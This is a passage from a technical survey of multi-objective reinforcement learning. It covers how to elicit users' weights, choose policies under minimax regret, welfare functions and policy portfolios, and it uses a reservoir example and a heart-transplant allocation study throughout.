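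Zilberstein and colleagues learn the weights in two phases. They ask the user about hypothetical outcomes, which need not be achievable by any available policy. All the outcomes are points at distance 1 from the origin.

The first phase uses cutting planes:

1. The algorithm keeps track of the region of weights that fit the answers so far, with a small tolerance for mistakes.
2. It finds the region's analytic centre, a point well away from all the boundaries. Without the tolerance, and if no answer was a tie, this is

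$$\bar{\mathbf{w}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \Big(-\sum_i \log w_i - \sum_m \log\big(\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x}_m - \mathbf{y}_m)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_m$ is the outcome that the user preferred in question $m$ and $\mathbf{y}_m$ is the other one.

3. It constructs two outcomes that would be about equally good under the central weights, and that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.
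4. The user's answer cuts the region close to its centre.

With two objectives, the centre starts at $w = 0.5$, and the first question compares (0.81, 0.59) with (0.59, 0.81). If the user prefers the first outcome, their weight is above 0.5 and the centre moves to about 0.79.

This phase usually progresses quickly, but there is no advance limit on how many questions it might need, and it can stall when the user's weights have to be very precise. The algorithm therefore switches to sieving after a fixed number of questions.

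Sieving relies on a geometric fact. Among outcomes at distance 1 from the origin, a linear user's favourite points in exactly the same direction as their weights, so finding the favourite outcome also finds the weights. The algorithm covers the possible outcomes with a fine grid of candidates and then repeats three steps:

1. It draws a random sample of the remaining candidates and adds the best one found so far.
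2. The user sorts the sample by answering pairwise questions.
3. The algorithm removes every candidate that, given this order, cannot beat the winner.

The reservoir shows how the third step works. Suppose the user prefers D to B. The difference between their value vectors is (−6, 4), so this difference must have non-negative utility. The difference between D and A is

$$(-8,\, 8) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(-6,\, 4) + (0,\, \tfrac{8}{3}).$$

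Both parts have non-negative utility, so D must be at least as good as A, and the algorithm can remove A without asking about it. The same reasoning removes C. In the full algorithm, each round removes at least half of the remaining candidates on average. The answers from the first phase speed this up by ruling out any candidate that can't win under the weights that are still possible.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, both scaled to length 1, and let $T$ be the maximum number of questions in the first phase. The expected total number of questions is at most

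$$O\big(d^2 \log^2(1/\varepsilon)\, \log(d \log(1/\varepsilon))\big) + T.$$

This guarantee assumes error-free answers. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that always reaches this kind of accuracy needs at least on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions in the worst case. Ge and colleagues' method comes close to that limit, using $O(d \log(d/\varepsilon))$ questions.

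In simulations with six objectives, the two-phase algorithm needed about as many questions as Ge and colleagues' method, and fewer than either of its own phases did alone. It was more robust to noisy answers, with 30% less error. Its error still reached as much as about 0.35 at the highest noise level, an angle of about 20 degrees between the true and estimated weights.

Sieving can also work on a finished set of policies instead of a grid, and then finds a nearly optimal policy within that set. This could spare the user many questions when the set is large, such as the 327 policies for the Nile.

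### Learning priorities for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on the rules for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should receive an organ. They argue that this mixes up what people want the system to achieve with how it should achieve it, so they asked participants to compare the results of whole allocation systems on six objectives:

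- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients on the waiting list who don't receive a transplant
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that donor hearts travel

In one question, the second option offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the first and raised waiting-list survival from 53.5% to 67.4%, but it lowered the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 62.6% to 57.2%. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

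The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Each then answered ten random validation questions, which the researchers used to check the learned weights. They counted a prediction as correct if the model's score for the chosen option was no more than a given tolerance below its score for the other option.

| Tolerance | Correct, all validation answers | Correct, without "too close to call" |
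|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The sample was small and came from academic communities. Of the 26 participants, 14 had a doctorate, 16 were 35 or younger, and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The published demographics don't show whether any were patients or transplant doctors. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is similar to the number of large US transplant centres, but that doesn't make the participants representative of the people the policy affects.

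Another 22 people, almost half of those who started the survey, gave up after 8.3 questions on average. The researchers left them out of the results, so the average of about 40 questions covers only people who were willing to finish. Some of those who quit may have lost interest, but others may have found the trade-offs too hard or too uncomfortable.

### What the wrong predictions show about linearity

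The linear model got 24.2% of the validation answers wrong with no tolerance and 8.8% wrong with a tolerance of 0.1, so most of its errors were close calls. Tired or undecided participants would produce this pattern, but so would a utility function that curves gently. The remaining errors are harder to explain as indecision. They could be careless answers, or the participants could have thresholds or other non-linear preferences.

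Asking some questions twice would help separate these explanations. If participants contradicted themselves a fifth of the time, no model could be expected to do much better than this one. It would also help to look for sets of answers that no weights can explain, such as those of the reservoir user who prefers C to B and B to D.

Zilberstein and colleagues compared the linear model with language models, which aren't restricted to weighted sums. They used data from the 13 participants who had explained at least one of their choices in writing. They gave the language models each participant's earlier answers and explanations, and in some versions also the learned weights. The linear model predicted 82.3% of the validation answers correctly, and the best language-model method predicted 79.2%.

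That is a difference of four out of 130 validation answers. The result supports the linear model as a practical predictor, but it is weak evidence that the participants' preferences were linear, since the language models may have been bad at inferring preferences. Fitting a non-linear utility function to the same answers would test linearity more directly.

The subgroup results suggest that attention matters. The linear model was 82.3% accurate for these 13 people and 75.8% accurate overall, which implies about 69% for the other 13. Zilberstein and colleagues think the people who wrote explanations may have been more engaged and consistent.

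### From the weights to an allocation policy

The researchers averaged the participants' weights, which gave 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for waiting-list survival, and no more than 0.12 for each of the other four objectives. Participants disagreed considerably. The standard deviation was 0.20 for the weight on waiting-list survival and 0.16 for the weight on hard-to-match patients, which averaged 0.10.

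They then trained an allocation policy for the averaged utility function on data from January to March 2019, and tested it in a simulator on real data from the rest of that year. They compared it with the current US policy and with a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life. The competitive ratio is each policy's utility divided by that of an ideal planner who knows all future donors and patients.

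| Policy | Years of life gained per heart | Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | Miles per heart | Utility | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Greedy | 10.21 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.430 | 0.92 |
| Optimised for the learned weights | 10.10 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Ideal planner | 10.06 | 67.3% | 322 | 0.466 | 1.00 |

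The optimised policy is much better than the current one by this measure, although it transports hearts further. But the greedy policy, which uses no information about anyone's preferences, achieves over 90% of the improvement. Using the learned weights instead mainly raises the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients and slightly reduces years of life.

The greedy and optimised policies differ in utility by only 0.011. The validation tolerance of 0.1 appears to be measured on a similar scale, so a model can reach 91.2% accuracy at that tolerance and still be too imprecise to rank these two policies for an individual participant. The competitive ratio can't be used to check the ranking either, because it is calculated as if the learned utility function were correct.

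### Finding the weights by comparing policies

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask users to compare policies instead of hypothetical outcomes. They assume that the system knows the full decision problem, including the transition probabilities, and that the user has fixed, non-negative weights. They also assume that the user always identifies the better policy if two policies differ in utility by more than $\varepsilon$, and otherwise calls them "indistinguishable". Their method requires a "do nothing" policy that is worth zero on every objective.

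A simple comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much, and the "do nothing" policy fills this gap. The method has four steps:

1. It computes the best policy for each single objective, and the user picks their favourite among these.
2. It finds further policies whose value vectors point in new directions, so that together they provide enough equations to solve for the weights.
3. For each of these policies, it measures how much the user likes it relative to the favourite. It does this by mixing the better of the two with doing nothing, and adjusting the probabilities until the user can't tell the options apart.
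4. It solves the equations for the weights and computes the best policy for them.

Suppose the reservoir user has a weight of 0.6 on irrigation. A is then worth 6.4 and D is worth 4.8, so A is the favourite in the first step. In the third step, the user finds D as good as a lottery that runs A with probability 0.75 and does nothing otherwise. This gives the equation

$$9 - 7w = 0.75\,(1 + 9w),$$

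whose solution is $w = 0.6$. The best policy for this weight is B, which the method can recommend even though the user has never compared it with anything.

With $k$ objectives, the method needs $O(k \log(k/\varepsilon))$ comparisons. In the version with the better guarantee, the user loses at most $O(k^{13/6}\, \varepsilon^{1/3})$ in utility. This guarantee is fairly weak, because halving the bound on the loss requires a user who can notice differences one eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

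The lotteries may be the hardest part for real users. At the reservoir, doing nothing could mean never opening the gates, which provides neither irrigation nor flood protection. A user unwilling to risk that would keep choosing D until A was almost certain, and the method would overestimate how much they care about flood protection.

To show a policy to someone who can't read a long table of states and actions, Shao and colleagues represent it by at most $k + 1$ runs, each with a probability. The probability-weighted average of the runs' returns exactly equals the policy's value vector. A driver might see one route that takes 40 minutes with probability 90% and three hours with probability 10%, next to a train that always takes an hour. A Nile policy has four objectives, so it would need at most five runs. Sampling a few runs instead could miss rare disasters. However, the weighted runs,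 like the value vector, match the policy only on the listed objectives.

All these methods take the objectives as given. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies the reverse problem, where the objectives are unknown and the system has to learn them from comparisons.

### Inferring weights for a trained network

A preference-conditioned policy accepts any weights as input, so the system only has to find the right ones. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train such a policy, then keep it fixed and search for the weights by trial and error. They draw weights from a probability distribution, run the policy with them, observe a single score for the run, and shift the distribution towards weights that lead to higher scores.

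Yang and colleagues tested this on two tasks, each time with a hidden preference for a single objective. In the first task, the agent picks a fruit from a tree, and the objectives are six nutrients. After 15 runs, the method put a weight of 0.96 on protein when only protein counted and 0.75 on minerals when only minerals counted. The second task was a Super Mario game with five objectives, and the method had 100 runs. The largest weight was on the right objective in only three of the five versions, although Yang and colleagues describe the inferred weights as well aligned with the true preferences. When only defeating enemies counted, for example, the method gave 0.39 to collecting coins and 0.23 to enemies. These tests also don't show how well the method handles users who care about several objectives.

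Even a few runs can take a lot of effort from the user, because each run needs a numerical score that reflects the hidden utility function. Zintgraf and colleagues wanted to spare people this kind of judgement. If users could give exact scores, and the system also recorded the value vector of each run, six suitable runs would be enough to solve for six weights directly. The method makes more sense when the score comes from the task itself, as in a video game.

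Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, let users express their preferences in more natural ways. They trained a preference-conditioned policy for a household robot with five objectives, such as speed and safety, and then inferred the weights from a demonstration, comparisons or a written instruction. They measured accuracy by the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. They also showed participants pairs of runs and counted how often participants preferred the one intended for the scenario.

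| What the user supplies | Cosine similarity | Intended run preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| 50 comparisons of two runs | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| 25 comparisons of two groups, with two runs each | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| 10 comparisons of two groups, with five runs each | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| One written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.61 | 60.0% |

These similarities are less impressive than they look, because equal weights on all five objectives would score 0.45 against the weights of a user who cares about only one objective, and 0.63 against those of a user who cares equally about two. Each scenario prioritised one or two objectives, so by this measure the written instruction may have done little better than equal weights, and the 50 ordinary comparisons probably did worse.

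Comparing groups worked best on both measures, perhaps because two runs with the same weights show more clearly what those weights do. But even with a similarity of 0.94, people preferred the intended run only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accurate weights therefore don't guarantee that the user will like what the robot does.

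## Choosing while the utility function stays unknown

In the methods so far, the system questions the user until it can identify their best policy. Sometimes it has to stop earlier, because the user loses patience or a decision is due. A dam operator, for example, has to run some policy tonight even if the ministry hasn't replied. The system then can't guarantee the best policy, but it may still be able to choose one with a known limit on the user's loss.

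### Three rules that don't need the exact weights

Let $\mathcal{U}$ contain every utility function that fits what is known about the user, and let $S$ be the solution set. The regret of a policy under one of these functions is the utility lost by running it instead of the best policy in the set:

$$R(\pi, u) = \max_{\pi' \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) - u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}).$$

This is the selection loss for a user who has that utility function. The maximum regret is the largest such loss over all the functions that are still possible, and the minimax regret rule picks the policy whose maximum regret is smallest:

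$$MR(\pi) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi, u), \qquad \pi_{\text{MMR}} = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} MR(\pi).$$

There are two common alternatives. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility. Expected utility instead uses a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible utility functions, and picks the policy with the highest average:

$$\pi_{\text{EU}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\big[u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\big].$$

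(The set-quality measure of the same name has a maximum inside the average. This rule has to commit to one policy first.)

If the reservoir operator knows only that the utility function is linear, $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. A policy's regret is then always largest at $w = 0$ or $w = 1$.

| Policy | Regret at $w = 0$ | Regret at $w = 1$ | Maximum regret | Lowest utility | Expected utility, every $w$ equally likely |
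|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| C | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.95 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5.5 |

Minimax regret and expected utility with this prior both select B. Maximin selects C, even though C isn't the best policy for any user with a linear utility function. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, criticise maximin for being too conservative in this way. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a utility function only if another policy does better under that same function.

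Maximizing expected utility assumes the most because it requires a prior over utility functions. If the functions are linear, only the average weights matter, since $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}] \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. Treating every $w$ as equally likely therefore leads to the same choice as knowing that $w = 0.5$, and a prior with an average of 0.3 would lead to D. The rule also doesn't limit how much utility a user with unusual preferences could lose.

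Minimax regret requires no probabilities and guarantees that no policy in the set beats B by more than 4, whatever the user's weights are. But the choice depends on extreme users, even if they are very unlikely.

The minimax-regret choice also depends on which other policies are in the set. Without A, the maximum regrets would be 4 for B, 2.6 for C and 6 for D, so the rule would pick C. The choice between B and C would therefore change if an algorithm failed to find A, even though neither policy had changed.

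Allowing lotteries would lower the limit. Running B with probability 0.8 and D with probability 0.2 gives a maximum regret of 3.2. Regan and Boutilier's policies can randomise in this way, but the running example does not allow lotteries.

### Using regret to choose questions and to stop

Suppose the user now says that B is better than D. Their weight must then be at least 0.4, which rules out the weights at which A's regret was highest. The maximum regret of A falls from 8 to 1.6 (at $w = 0.4$), and that of B falls from 4 to 2 (at $w = 1$). The recommendation therefore changes to A, even though the user hasn't compared A with any other policy.

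Choosing A is consistent with the user's preference for B over D, because A has higher utility than both for many of the remaining weights. If all the remaining weights are equally likely, A also has the higher expected utility, at 7.3 compared with 7.1 for B.

The system can use the same calculation to judge how useful a question would be before asking it. For each possible answer, it works out which policy it would recommend and what that policy's maximum regret would be.

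| First question | If the user prefers the first | If the user prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | Run A, maximum regret 0 | Run C, maximum regret 2.6 |
| B or D? | Run A, maximum regret 1.6 | Run D, maximum regret 0 |
| A or D? | Run A, maximum regret 1.0 | Run D, maximum regret 1.0 |

The third question has the smallest worst-case loss. If the user can accept a loss of 1, the system can stop after asking it, whatever the answer. If the user wants certainty, asking about B and D may be better, because the system needs no further questions if the answer is D and one more, about A and B, if the answer is B.

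Maximum regret gives a clear rule for when to stop asking the user questions, which many of the earlier methods lack. Questioning ends when the user would rather accept the current maximum regret than answer another question. Unlike a rule based on a Gaussian process's estimate of the risk, this one doesn't need a well-calibrated probability model.

The method needs truthful answers. A user with $w = 0.35$ who mistakenly said they preferred B to D would get A and lose 2.4, which is above the stated limit of 1.6. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

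### Minimax regret in large decision problems

The calculation is easy when the set of policies is already computed and the utility functions are linear. It takes one small linear program for each ordered pair of policies, so a set of 51 policies needs 2,550. Finding the best policy for the whole decision problem is much harder, because there are far too many policies to list.

Regan and Boutilier studied ordinary decision problems in which the reward for each action in each state is unknown. A policy's value is $\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and $f(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy does so. This is a weighted sum, so the problem resembles choosing a policy for a user with linear utility and one objective for each state-action pair. The unknown rewards serve as the weights, although they can be negative and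 need not sum to 1.

Their algorithm works like a game against an opponent:

1. It finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret against a short list of opponents, each consisting of a possible reward function and the best policy for it.
2. It searches all the possible reward functions for the one under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the value from the first step, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new opponent to the list and repeats.

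The second step is slow because it uses a binary variable for every state-action pair. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

The system narrows down the rewards by asking "Is this reward at least $b$?", with $b$ in the middle of the range still possible. Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other, the "current solution" strategy, multiplies each width by how often the recommended policy or its strongest opponent would collect that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product, so it doesn't ask about rewards that neither policy reaches.

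A system can find the right policy while most of the utility function is still unknown. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the second strategy reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. The recommended policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served mainly to prove it. At the end, the ranges of the unknown rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original width. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6%, but lowered regret more slowly.

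A larger test, on sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the system asked about only 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions. In both tests, simulated users answered without mistakes. A real user might struggle to say whether one reward in one state is at least 0.4, although Regan and Boutilier note that the question can be rephrased as a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery.

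Later work sped up the search for opponents. The strongest opponent's policy must be optimal for some possible reward function, so the search only needs to cover policies with this property. Regan and Boutilier call these policies "nondominated", and the set of them is closely related to a convex coverage set. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives an algorithm that finds them one at a time. The algorithm tries changing a single action in the policies it already has and looks for a reward function that would make the changed policy better than every policy found so far. If there is one, the algorithm solves the decision problem for that reward function and adds the resulting policy.

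*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) uses the fact that each of these policies is optimal in one region of the possible rewards. The algorithm calculates the borders of a region and finds the best policy on the other side of each one. For the reservoir, it could start with D at $w = 0$, cross the border at 0.4 to find B, and cross the border at 2/3 to find A. Its running time is proportional to the number of policies, whereas each step of the 2010 algorithm takes longer as its list grows.

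Even so, the list can be very long. In Oh and Kim's largest random problems, with 64 states and 5 actions, it averaged about 10,700 policies. An early-stopping version of the 2010 algorithm came within 10% of the true minimax regret with only about 56 of these policies, in 147 seconds. Oh and Kim's approximate version needed about 575 because it doesn't search for the most useful policies first, but it took 19 seconds. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, go further, adding and removing policies while the questioning continues.

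Zilberstein and colleagues object that a regret limit applies only to the set of policies it was calculated for. Suppose the reservoir user's answers place $w$ between 0.4 and 2/3, so B has no regret. If engineers later find a policy with value (9.5, 3.5), it will be better than B for any $w$ above 0.5, and the old answers don't establish whether $w$ is that high. Good estimates of the weights would still be useful for the new set. The objection matters for transplant rules, which change over time, but much less for an operator who chooses once from a finished set.

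### Closeness to an ideal point

Engineers often skip the utility function and pick the policy closest to the ideal point, also called the utopia point, which is (10, 9) for the reservoir. The straight-line distance to that point is about 4.5 for B, 5.2 for C, and 8 for both A and D, so they would pick B. This method seems neutral because nobody has to state any weights.

The rule isn't neutral, because the units act as weights. If an engineer records flood protection in units half as large, every flood value doubles. B is then 8.2 from the utopia point and C is 6.9, so the rule picks C, even though the dam, the policies and the user haven't changed.

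Minimax regret has the same weakness. With no information about linear weights, a policy's maximum regret is its largest shortfall from the utopia point in any one objective. In the new units, this is 8 for B and 5.2 for C, so minimax regret also switches to C. Expected utility with every $w$ equally likely switches from B to D, because that assumption means something different in each system of units.

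Parisi, Blank and colleagues, in *Local-utopia Policy Selection for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an unscaled distance favours objectives with large numerical values, so they rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1. This removes the effect of the units but introduces another preference, because it treats the full ranges of all objectives as equally important. It would be strange to assume this for a reservoir where the worst flood wets a footpath and the worst drought ruins the harvest.

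The ranges can also depend on which policies the algorithm finds. Suppose it adds a policy worth (0, 9.1), which gives up all irrigation for slightly more flood protection. Hardly any user would want this policy, but it widens the irrigation range from 8 to 10, so every irrigation shortfall becomes smaller after rescaling. The largest rescaled shortfall is now 0.51 for B and 0.45 for C, so a rule that minimises it switches from B to C.

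Besides the global utopia point, Parisi and colleagues use a "local utopia", which is a target the user names for every objective. The algorithm finds the policy on the rescaled front closest to this target. It then picks the final policy from those within a chosen distance of that one, using a further rule such as the best ratio of gains to losses. A reservoir user who asks for (7, 7) would start at C, and one who asks for (8, 6) would start at B. Because the targets give the algorithm information about the user, this method is closer to preference elicitation than to choosing with an unknown utility function.

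Parisi and colleagues tried 280 preference settings on a reservoir problem with three objectives and 333 policies. Their distance rule reached 121 different policies, while a weighted sum reached 43 and returned the same policy for 60 different weight settings. The distance rule can therefore reach many parts of the front, but the test doesn't show whether users get what they want. Parisi and colleagues explain that this is hard to test because the right rule depends on the user's goal, which is unknown. In their example, a user wants a "reasonable trade-off" among policies worth (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). The distance rule picks the middle policy because it is closest to (1, 1), while an equally weighted sum gives all three the same score and could return either extreme.

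### When the utility function is unknown because people disagree

The discussion so far has assumed one user whose utility function others don't know. The countries on the Nile may each know very well what they want, but they have no agreed way of combining their interests, and asking any one country more questions won't produce one.

A social welfare function combines the utilities of several stakeholders into one number. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use a family of these functions called generalised $p$-means. For $N$ stakeholders with positive utilities $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

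$$f(\mathbf{x}, p) = \begin{cases} \min_i x_i & p = -\infty, \\ \big(\prod_i x_i\big)^{1/N} & p = 0, \\ \big(\tfrac{1}{N} \sum_i x_i^p\big)^{1/p} & \text{for other } p \leq 1. \end{cases}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, or utilitarian welfare. At $p = 0$ it is the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, and at $p = -\infty$ only the worst-off stakeholder counts. Lower values of $p$ give more importance to worse-off stakeholders. Averaging the participants' linear weights, as Zilberstein and colleagues did, is equivalent to choosing $p = 1$.

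Suppose the two reservoir values are the utilities of the farmers and of the town. B is best at $p = 1$, where its average is 6.5, and at $p = 0$. C is best when $p$ is below about −2.8. At $p = -\infty$, B scores 5 and C scores 5.5, so B reaches 91% of the best possible score. The parties may therefore be able to run B without settling their argument about fairness, if they can accept a loss of up to 9% at any of these values of $p$.

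Kim and colleagues generalise this idea with the $\alpha$-approximate portfolio, a set of policies that contains, for every $p$ from $-\infty$ to 1, a policy with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible score. For the reservoir, {B} and {C} are each such a portfolio for $\alpha = 0.9$, with C reaching 92% of the best average at $p = 1$. For $\alpha = 0.95$, {B, C} is enough. Unlike a convex coverage set, it includes C and omits A and D. The $p$-means treat all stakeholders alike, so they never favour a policy that serves only the farmers or only the town.

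The algorithm first finds the best policy for a very low $p$, chosen so that this policy is good enough for everything below it. It then searches for the highest $p$ up to which it can guarantee that the policy stays good enough, finds the best policy for that value, and continues until it reaches $p = 1$. If the largest possible reward is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the number of policies is at most

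$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}\right).$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders, because the algorithm only has to cover different values of a single number, $p$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about ten times as large.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems: dividing aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, choosing which mothers should receive calls from health workers in an Indian health programme, and running a taxi fairly on four routes. The table shows each portfolio's score as a fraction of the best possible score, at the value of $p$ where that fraction was lowest.

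| Problem | One policy | Two policies | Largest portfolio | Same size, random values of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.706 | 0.904 | 1.000 (5 policies) | 0.889 |
| Health calls | 0.924 | 0.982 | 1.000 (7 policies) | 0.953 |
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.99 (10 policies) | 0.65 |

Small portfolios did well, but the "best possible score" in these tests meant the best among a fixed collection of trained policies, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a much better policy that nobody had trained. The taxi scores also rose and fell as the portfolio grew. With eight policies the score was 0.87, below the target of 0.9, probably because of randomness in training.

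In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study the related question of how many policies are worth preparing. They minimise the maximum regret of a set of $k$ policies across several possible versions of the environment, assuming that someone identifies the true version just before the policy runs, as when a rescue team inspects a disaster area. In all six types of problem, adding the second policy brought the largest improvement, and in two of them it removed all regret. The reservoir example follows the same pattern for users with linear utility functions, with maximum regret falling from 4 for B alone to 1 for {A, D} and 0 for {A, B, D}.

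These gains depend on choosing the right policy from the set. Lutz and colleagues can assume the rescue team will do so because it sees which roads are blocked, but inspecting the reservoir won't reveal the correct value of $p$. When a portfolio has two or more policies, someone still has to pick one, and the portfolio's guarantee holds only if they pick well. In the health programme, one portfolio had three policies that favoured different age and education groups, and Kim and colleagues leave the choice to the staff.

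Portfolios for linear weights also leave the final choice to the user, but they make it much easier by reducing the number of options. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) builds small sets of language models that balance objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In one experiment, the method started with 14,911 combinations of weights on four objectives, trained models for only 11 or 12 of them, and kept five. A company could offer these five as presets. The paper points out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like the model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so offering a menu of real models may be more useful than asking for weights.

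### Pluralistic alignment and voting

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems that respect people's differing values instead of training them towards one average preference. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reward may represent the average person and neglect minorities. With several objectives, designers can keep values such as safety and personal freedom separate, and the system can switch policies without retraining when preferences change.

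Designers can also give each stakeholder their own objective and combine these with a welfare function. One option is the generalised Gini function, which sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weights to the lowest:

$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots$$

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this function, and notes that economists first developed it to measure income inequality. The function treats stakeholders alike, since only their rank matters, but the weights still have to be chosen. In the reservoir example, a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off party gives B a score of 5.9 and C 5.77, while a weight of 0.8 puts C ahead, with 5.68 to B's 5.6.

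In the most ambitious version, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over shared values, and a welfare function combines the results. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no system that did this. They also warn that most of the field's algorithms are efficient only with two to four objectives, while one well-known theory of human values includes ten values.

The simplest way to choose by vote is to pick the policy that scores higher on more objectives. This doesn't require specifying a utility function, but objectives are only measurements, and counting them doesn't show what a user wants. If one policy is worth (5, 5, 5) and another (5.1, 5.1, 0), the second wins by two objectives to one, although most users would surely prefer the first. The result also depends on how the designers divided the problem into objectives. Two of the four Nile objectives concern Egypt (its irrigation and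 its dam), so counting objectives would give Egypt two votes and Sudan and Ethiopia one each.

A vote among the countries themselves makes more sense, because each country can weigh all the objectives before it votes. Vamplew and colleagues consider this possible but slow, and subject to the known problems of voting systems. For example, Egypt might rank three policies X, Y, Z, while Sudan ranks them Y, Z, X and Ethiopia ranks them Z, X, Y. Two countries then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a majority would prefer a different policy whichever one they choose.

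## Asking about preferences before or during learning

On the Nile problem, one algorithm returned 51 policies on average, but a user can run only one. The work spent on the other 50 is wasted unless someone else needs them or the user changes their mind. Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, objects to computing the whole set first because this takes a lot of computation and still leaves the user with many policies to choose from. The alternative is to ask about preferences earlier. The heart-transplant study learned the weights first and then trained a policy for those weights. Interactive methods alternate between asking questions and training.

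### The interactive loop

An interactive method trains a few policies, asks the user about them, rules out the utility functions that don't fit the answers, and then trains more policies where the user's best policy may still lie. Suppose the reservoir user has linear utility with a weight of 0.3 on irrigation, and nobody has trained any policies yet.

1. The system trains one policy for $w = 0$ and one for $w = 1$, which gives D and A.
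2. The user prefers D to A. These tie at $w = 0.5$, so the system can ignore all higher weights.
3. The system trains a policy for $w = 0.5$ and finds B.
4. The user prefers D to B, so their weight is at most 0.4.
5. The system trains for $w = 0.4$ and finds nothing better than D.

D is now the best policy at both ends of the remaining range, 0 and 0.4. With linear utility, a policy that is best at both ends is also best for every weight in between, so the search can stop. This took four training runs, while finding the full convex coverage set takes five because the system must also check $w = 2/3$, where A and B tie. The difference can be much larger on problems with many policies, where one answer from the user may rule out dozens of training runs.

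### When a guided search is cheaper

If the full set costs $F$ to compute and a guided search costs $G$ per user, then serving $n$ users costs $F$ with the set and $nG$ with guided searches. The set is cheaper once

$$n > F/G.$$

For the reservoir, two users would need eight training runs with guided searches but five with the full set. A user who changes their mind counts as a new user if the search has to start again. With a finished set, a user can answer all the questions in one sitting, but with an interactive method they must be available during training.

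A guided search isn't always cheaper even for one user. Zeng tested this in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, by adding questions to an existing algorithm that trains a population of policies and predicts which ones to train further, and with which weights. After a warm-up period, the user picks their favourite policy so far in each round. If its value in some objective is $z$, the algorithm sets a lower bound for that objective at

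$$\ell(z) = z - \delta\sqrt{|z|},$$

where $\delta$ controls how much slack to allow. Only policies that meet the bounds in every objective can receive further training.

Zeng measured how many training steps the guided and unguided versions each needed, over five runs, to reach a target. A simulated user always picked the policy closest to the target. The tasks were to drive a car up a hill, trading time against fuel, and to make the HalfCheetah robot run, trading speed against energy.

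| Task and target | Guided: million steps | Guided: failed runs | Unguided: million steps | Unguided: failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
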